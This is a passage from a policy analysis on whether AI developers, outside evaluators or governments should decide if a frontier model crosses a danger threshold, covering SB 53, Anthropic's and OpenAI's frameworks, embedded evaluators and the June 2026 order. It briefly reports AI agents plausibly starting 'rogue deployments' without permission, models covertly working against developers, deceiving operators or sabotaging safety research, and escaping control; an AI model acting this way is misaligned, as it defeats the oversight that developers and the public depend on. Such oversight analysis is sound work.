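Mowshowitz agreed with the finding on CB-2. He thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but he doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. He also asked what result would have counted as crossing. The definition of CB-2 does not help much, because it is hard to see how many days of saved work, or what feasibility score, would show that a model can replace a leading specialist. In his view, Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition, which usually leads to good decisions.

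An informed outsider reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, so there is no sign that the company skewed this decision in its own favour. But he relied on evidence that Anthropic had selected and published. If a competitor had disagreed, neither side could have cited a number that proved it right.

### SB 53 and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law applies to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). Each company still chooses the thresholds in its framework, but it must follow the framework and may not mislead the public about whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek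 penalties for violations, potentially amounting to millions of dollars.

The first public test came within weeks, on 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold and was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

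The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. The dispute was about one passage in the framework, which requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk to prevent them from deceiving their operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

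OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but pointed out that the system card clarified it. It said the model had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks, and that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

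Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. Encode sponsored SB 53, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so Calvin had an interest in seeing the law enforced. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's account of what it meant by the disputed passage may well be true, but it handled two uncertain results in opposite ways. It assumed the model's hacking abilities were High when it could not tell whether they were, yet it relied on substitute tests to conclude that the extra safeguards were unnecessary when it could not measure autonomy directly. Its framework let it choose in both cases, and it announced its reading of the passage in the document that accompanied the model.

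SB 53 at least lets someone other than the company interpret the text, though only after the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks the law demands very little because a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed. OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025 but called for a stronger law in August 2026. One expert told Fortune that the call might partly be an attempt to hinder competitors.

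A dispute like this one may be harder to bring in future. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, as the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. If the attorney general or a court decided that SB 53 covers only the compliance document, a company could break a stricter promise in its voluntary policy without breaching its legal duty to follow its framework. It would still have to avoid misleading statements about compliance.

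### A threshold that its author can rewrite

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes corrected mistakes. The first version contained a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but Anthropic later decided that the abilities described there did not call for its stricter safeguards. An agreement that fixed that threshold in 2023 would have imposed those safeguards on models that, in Anthropic's later view, did not need them.

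Other changes are harder to judge from outside. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would keep staff from rushing. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the lapses. But it doubled the time allowed after missing a deadline, which a party to an agreement could not do on its own.

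The largest change came with version 3 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not unconditionally commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic is no longer automatically required to withhold a model that crosses one of its thresholds, except in a few scenarios that depend on what rivals are doing.

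Anthropic replaced its fixed lists of safeguards for future models with written arguments that the risks are under control. Two weeks earlier, it had reported that showing that a model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, even though many readers had taken it as binding. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the new Risk Reports and preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. It also noted that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both assessments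 seem fair, but the policy is still not a dependable substitute for an agreement, because a competitor that withheld a model because it relied on the earlier promise would have had no say in the change.

Smaller revisions can matter as much for a particular model. Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026. Two weeks later, it released Mythos 5 and found it below that threshold, with less confidence than before. The company said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about, and it published a marked-up copy, so there is no reason to assume bad faith. But the timing would be hard to defend to a rival that was holding back a model under the old definition.

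Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. One way a model can cross it is if overall AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic specified that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have concluded that the threshold was crossed. But under the July wording, Anthropic could find its models below the threshold even if METR's estimate was correct.

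OpenAI has changed its limits too. Until April 2025, it promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under the revised framework, it could release models rated High if they had adequate safeguards, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High ten months later.

### Several thresholds do not make one agreement

When METR compiled its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a dozen developers had published safety policies. The policies have a good deal in common, but they don't treat the same model alike. OpenAI's policy has a threshold for hacking abilities and Anthropic's doesn't, so a model with the abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex would trigger required safeguards at OpenAI but be left to executives' discretion at Anthropic. Both companies would be complying with their own policies and with the Seoul commitments.

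The signatories could fix this by adopting one threshold and one set of tests, while still letting each developer apply them to its own models. That would improve on the present arrangement and keep most of the advantages of speed and secrecy. It would not help much with a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the parties disagreed about what the words meant. Competitors also could not easily check a determination like the one on Mythos 5.2, because the evidence they would most want to see includes trade secrets and dangerous details that the developer has good reason to withhold.

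In the long term, Anthropic itself would prefer third parties, rather than developers, to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment. It suggests that independent auditors or standards bodies could do this work by voluntary arrangement until governments set up such a system.

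## The case for letting an outside evaluator decide

The signatories to a release agreement could let an outside evaluator decide whether a model crosses the threshold. In autumn 2026 several evaluators agreed to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. None of them can stop a release, so giving one the final decision would be a large change.

### What an outsider adds

An outside evaluator loses no sales when it finds a model too dangerous to release. This matters even if the developer is honest, because people tend to stop checking once they have the answer they hoped for. OpenAI says it uses outside testers partly to guard against "self-confirmation".

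One evaluator could also hold every developer to the same standard. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a shared auditor would run the same tests on all developers' models and apply the same threshold, even where the developers' own policies differ. METR has come closest to doing this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. A shared auditor looks more realistic than it did in 2023 because four competitors let the same outsider examine them and publish its conclusions, although they did not promise to act on what it found.

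Skilled outsiders also catch mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests, that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this.

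METR also reviewed a result close to a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the report's private version, in which Anthropic put the figure just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR had read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, just short of the doubling mentioned in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A competitor with only the public report could not have known how close the figure was to two.

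### A shared auditor by contract

In Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor scheme, each developer signs a contract authorising the same auditor to test every frontier model the developer builds. The auditor writes and updates the tests with advice from the developers. If a model fails, the auditor informs its developer, which must pause work on it. The auditor then notifies the other developers, who have agreed in advance to pause work on similar models. Nobody may resume until the auditor gives permission.

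Suppose a model from one of three developers fails a hacking test. The auditor tells the other two that a model has failed and what kind of work they must stop. The developers don't have to discuss the model with each other, which Alaga and Schuett think could reduce the risk of breaking antitrust law. A release agreement could use a milder version of the contract that requires only the developer of the failed model to withhold it.

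The auditor would have to make sure that the model it tested is the one the company releases. In 2023, for example, outsiders examined a version of GPT-4 that differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggest computing a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights and having the company that supplies the computers confirm that the released model matches. A later update would change the fingerprint, so the auditor would need to test again or decide which updates are too small to matter.

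A contract is also easier to break than a law. Courts often order a party that breaks a contract to pay compensation rather than do what it promised, so a developer could release the model and treat the penalty as a business cost. Alaga and Schuett propose penalties tied to revenue and large enough to deter this.

Alaga and Schuett expected developers to be wary of giving one organisation so much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars. Developers might accept only if they trusted the auditor, thought its tests objective and saw their main competitors sign too. Even so, Alaga and Schuett thought this version came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might agree to. In 2023 METR was the only organisation they knew of that could act as the auditor.

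### How deep an audit has to go

A shared auditor would need extensive access before competitors trusted its findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such audits might work. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit if developers bought more audits. Auditors would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it.

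The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, and the auditor assesses risks across the company.
- AAL-3 would require the auditor to take still less for granted, but auditors do not yet have the methods or organisation to do it.
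- AAL-4 is also out of reach for now. An auditor at this level could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance. This access could include models' inner workings, training processes, interviews with staff, and records of the company's decisions and how it divides its computing power. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and pass on only a summary.

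Parties to a release agreement would probably want more assurance than they can get now. A company withholding a profitable model will want to be sure that its rival has not hidden a bad test result from the auditor, and only an AAL-4 audit would rule that out. An AAL-2 audit would still give clearly more assurance than the rival's own system card.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For instance, a developer that loosened its filters after passing an audit could not keep citing the result. New releases and serious incidents would prompt fresh reviews. The developer could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions. The complete report would go to the developer's executives and board, and in some cases to a regulator. The public might get a redacted version.

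A power to stop releases is not among the proposal's eight design principles. The parties to an agreement would have to add one.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". The company gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and the use of its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it wants evaluators to see the safety evidence it has to keep secret and to share reasoned conclusions about it. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

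Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can require redactions to METR's publications but cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Under earlier, stricter terms, Anthropic had the right to block METR's review of another part of the August report, or to remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

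Redactions can still leave readers with very little to check. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe the important gaps, so readers at least know that something is missing.

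OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms most fully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds details about all four.

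| Evaluator and company | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access to internal tools | Risk assessments | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions; METR can disclose them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and researchers | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
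| METR at OpenAI | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring is also planned | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
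| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some lessons |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees is useful because they can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms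 it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but insisted that it did not meet Altman's pledge. Both points seem right, and six weeks is very little time to learn how a company tests its models.

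The assessments at OpenAI would be of limited use to a release agreement even if the assessors had full access. OpenAI says the assessments focus on alignment and safeguards while it trains models and uses them internally. None of the four organisations is tasked with finding out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, or with deciding whether OpenAI may sell it.

### Power to report and power to forbid

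The published terms at Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators some power to tell the public that a model is too dangerous, but no power to make the developer withhold it.

On 5 November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had in mid-July, more than three months earlier. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. METR had not called for a halt, and it agreed that the earlier models posed little risk of catastrophe. But if it had thought Mythos 5.2 too dangerous, it could only have said so and hoped that Anthropic or the government would act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

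Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings, so an alarming result should reach people who oversee the company. OpenAI calls the committee independent, but the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The directors, not Transluce, would decide what to do about the findings.

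Publishing can still put pressure on a developer. NPR reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic led to calls for new regulation. A developer also knows that an evaluator it throws out will probably explain why. But this pressure builds slowly, and a developer may have only days to decide on a release. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but a warning about an open-weight model is too late if it comes after the release.

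Developers could give the shared auditor the missing power by promising, in a short clause of a release agreement, not to release a model until the auditor has found it below the threshold. Some proposals would instead require evaluators by law. In either case, the auditor would have far more responsibility than METR or Apollo has today, and the objections to outside evaluators would become more serious.

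### Shopping for auditors and suing them

A developer that can choose among several auditors has a reason to hire the most lenient one, and an auditor that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that this danger is real. The White House accord does nothing to prevent it.

A single shared auditor removes most of the choice of auditor, but the signatories could still threaten to replace one that finds too many models dangerous. A fixed term of several years would help, as would a rule that no single developer can dismiss the auditor. If there are several auditors, Brundage and colleagues would require standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They would also set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors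 of listed companies, which could withdraw accreditation. They want to find ways for auditors to depend less on money from the companies they audit. METR and Transluce already decline payment for their embedded work, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs.

Lawsuits are a problem whether there is one auditor or many. Suppose an auditor finds that a model exceeds the threshold, and the developer loses $5 billion in sales while making the model safer. The developer might sue, claiming that the auditor tested carelessly. If the auditor instead clears the model and criminals use it in an attack, the victims might sue. A small nonprofit could not pay damages that large in either case. The developer would know exactly what it had lost and could afford excellent lawyers, so fear of a lawsuit could easily make an auditor too lenient.

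The signatories could agree in their contracts not to sue over findings made in good faith, but they cannot waive the rights of victims, who are not parties. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. Careless auditors would rightly remain liable. But best practice for testing dangerous models changes quickly, and courts might struggle to determine what it was on a given date.

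### Whether there are enough evaluators

METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It dealt with one question at one company. If every release needed as much work, Anthropic's four releases between June and November would have occupied about five evaluators full-time. Covering all six companies that signed the White House accord might take about thirty, and tests for biology and hacking would need their own specialists.

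Paying thirty experts would be a small expense for companies of this size, though recruiting them quickly would be hard. The eleven weeks are more of a problem, because Anthropic's releases were on average about seven weeks apart. An auditor that started work on a finished model could still be testing it when the next one was ready.

Evaluators embedded in a company can start work before the final version of a model is ready. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version miss dangers that arise while a company uses a model internally. Evaluators who follow a model through training would also have less to learn at the end. Several organisations could share the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and automate the parts they repeat for every model. Anthropic already works with METR, SecureBio and the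 consultancy Accenture. Sharing and automating the work would increase capacity, but an agreement would still need one body to combine the results into a determination.

An evaluator that holds a developer's secrets is a target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security. Working on the developer's own equipment reduces this risk because less material has to leave the developer's systems.

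### Friends, critics and opinions

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A company outside this social circle, such as xAI or a Chinese developer, might reasonably doubt that METR would treat it the same way it treats Anthropic.

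Commercial ties are also a concern. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but the parties to an agreement would not want an auditor that one of them might buy.

Developers may also worry that evaluators are too quick to see danger, since many people go into this work because they fear what AI could do. METR's record does not support a simple version of either suspicion. It publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and thought a threshold might have been crossed earlier than the company had acknowledged, yet in both reviews it agreed that the risk was low. Two reviews are limited evidence, however, and METR knew when it wrote them that they would not block a release.

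An evaluator's opinions affect the verdict most where testing methods are weak. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Cotra gives this as the main worry about asking third parties to "verify" safety. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims an auditor could confirm or refute. A verdict would therefore rest on judgement that outsiders cannot inspect, so Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public.

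The objection is weaker for hacking, where testers can at least count the systems a model breaks into. It is strong for automated research, where METR and Anthropic were both very uncertain how to interpret the evidence and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found useful. A release agreement could let a second evaluator, also bound to secrecy, read the complete evidence before a decision takes effect. Competitors would still have to accept the decision without seeing the evidence for it, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

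## The case for letting a government body decide

A government can forbid a release, which no outside evaluator can do today. The parties to a release agreement could promise to accept a government body's finding on each model, or a law could let that body decide with or without the developers' consent.

### What a government can do that others can't

How much risk the public should bear in exchange for a useful model is a political question, and neither a company nor a nonprofit has any special right to answer it. Governments already answer similar questions about medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations. If officials decide badly, legislators can question them, courts can overrule them and voters can replace the politicians who appointed them.

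Governments also know things about attackers that they can't tell a developer. Suppose a model is good at one difficult step in making a biological weapon. The danger depends partly on whether anyone is stuck at that step, and an intelligence agency may know of a group that is. An agency that breaks into foreign networks can also compare a model's hacking skills with those of its own specialists, and it may know which flaws in important systems remain unrepaired.

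A law would also bind every developer doing business in the country, including those that never signed the agreement or were founded after it. An executive who defies a court order can go to prison, which is a stronger deterrent than a contractual penalty.

A government's power to block a release is much weaker abroad. The US government can't order a Chinese developer not to publish a model's weights, and once they are online, Americans can download them as easily as anyone else.

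### The order of 2 June 2026

The US government took a first step towards judging models ten days before it shut down Fable 5. President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up both a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for testing the strongest ones early.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that protects civilian government networks) together run the classified process, which they use to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. There is some doubt about what the director determines. Read literally, the wording has the director determine where the threshold lies and leaves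 the finding on a particular model to "the Federal Government" in general. In practice, the NSA seems likely to have the main say in both.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is above the threshold. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the order puts the 30 days before this limited release, the public might get the model well after they end. Press accounts often describe the period instead as a 30-day review before public release.

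The order attaches no consequence to a bad test result. A developer could sell a covered model to the public as soon as the tests ended, or never submit it for testing. The order also bars officials from using its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, which would require developers to get permission before release. That bar covers only actions taken under the section itself, so it did not protect Anthropic when the Commerce Department used export law against Fable 5.

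The order gives a developer no way to appeal if it thinks the NSA has misjudged its model, and under its closing provisions it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Executive orders routinely include such a clause, and a developer can in theory stay out of the process. The lack of an appeal would matter far more if a release agreement obliged developers to withhold every covered model, because a secret finding could then cost a company billions of dollars in sales.

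The order covers only hacking. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but was poor at breaking into networks, would fall below the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI, the government institute with the most experience testing models before release, and it gives CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details just before officials briefed them. A company that was not invited would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

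More than ten companies attended the briefing on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the threshold stayed secret and that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Two people familiar with the meeting said that officials did not plan to ask for tests of open-weight models for now.

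Excluding open models from the framework is hard to defend on safety grounds. The exclusion has commercial and political support because Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that open models strengthen competition and cyber defence. But a release agreement that relied on the framework for its determinations would have none for open models, which most need one before release.

Later reporting added little. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in late August that the NSA had taken a key role in the testing, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know,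 including which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, similarly thinks the programme is voluntary in name only, because a company cannot really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. After the shutdown of Fable 5, few developers would want to risk refusing.

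It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because developers could train their models on published tasks and attackers could learn what the NSA finds difficult. Officials could still publish who decides, by what standard and within how many days. Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria before the August meeting, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept claims about AI solely on trust in an institution. Secret criteria are also a practical problem for a release agreement, because a company that withholds a model will want to know that its rival's model faced the same threshold, and it could learn only what officials chose to share.

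### CAISI, the UK institute and the EU AI Office

Most government testers examine models at the developer's invitation. But the European Union has given its AI Office, part of the European Commission, legal powers over models on the European market.

| Body | How it gets access to a model | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, under the June order | The developer volunteers it | Set the threshold for a covered model; the order gives it no power to block |
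| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Advise the developer and the rest of the government |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation | Report what it finds |
| EU AI Office | Legal power to demand it | Require safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements give CAISI access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has no power to delay a release, but the department it belongs to does. Fable 5 stayed offline after CAISI and the NSA found in June that Anthropic's first improvements were insufficient.

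The UK institute is not a regulator and has no such department backing it. Anthropic released Fable 5 even though the institute had found a jailbreak for it. Releasing it may have been the right decision, but the institute could not have stopped the release.

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), although a developer can contest this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office in several steps:

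1. The office asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code. A warning from the office's scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation.
3. The office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which may offer commitments to reduce the risk.
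4. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its formal powers are the strongest of any body in the table, and they cover open-weight models that pose a systemic risk. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, and a recall can't bring back weights that people have already downloaded.

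### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer might fear that a government would use its power over releases to block models for reasons other than safety. The best evidence for this fear is the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to the military use of Claude. The label is meant mainly for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage American systems.

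Anthropic challenged two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

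The dispute was not about whether Claude was too dangerous to release. The argument that won in the appeals court would apply to almost any developer, because they can all change the models they host, but the Pentagon used it against a company that had refused its terms. The designation may well be lawful. Developers still have reason to worry that an official finding about a model could depend on the developer's relationship with the government. Courts can correct such a finding, as the California case shows, but they took months over a dispute of this kind, and a release decision may take days.

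Politics can also make a government too lenient. The June order contains a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and refers to "global AI dominance". Officials who blocked a leading American model would be working against that aim. The NSA might also have an interest of its own, because a spy agency could use a powerful hacking model while nobody else had it. A judge, or an agency whose leaders served fixed terms, would be harder to influence.

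### Amodei's proposals and the Anthropic draft bill

Dario Amodei called for a government veto two days before the government shut down Fable 5. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) complains that legislation moves much more slowly than AI, but accepts that governments have grave powers and should usually not use them hastily. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to the US Federal Aviation Administration's testing regime. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published its own proposal, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

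The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was much more cautious. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. It is unfinished, with several amounts and time limits blank or in brackets, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, explain its main provisions:

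- Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess the most powerful models every 180 days. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.
- To block a model, the department would have to petition a federal court in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
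- The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend it.

Under the draft bill described in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is now.

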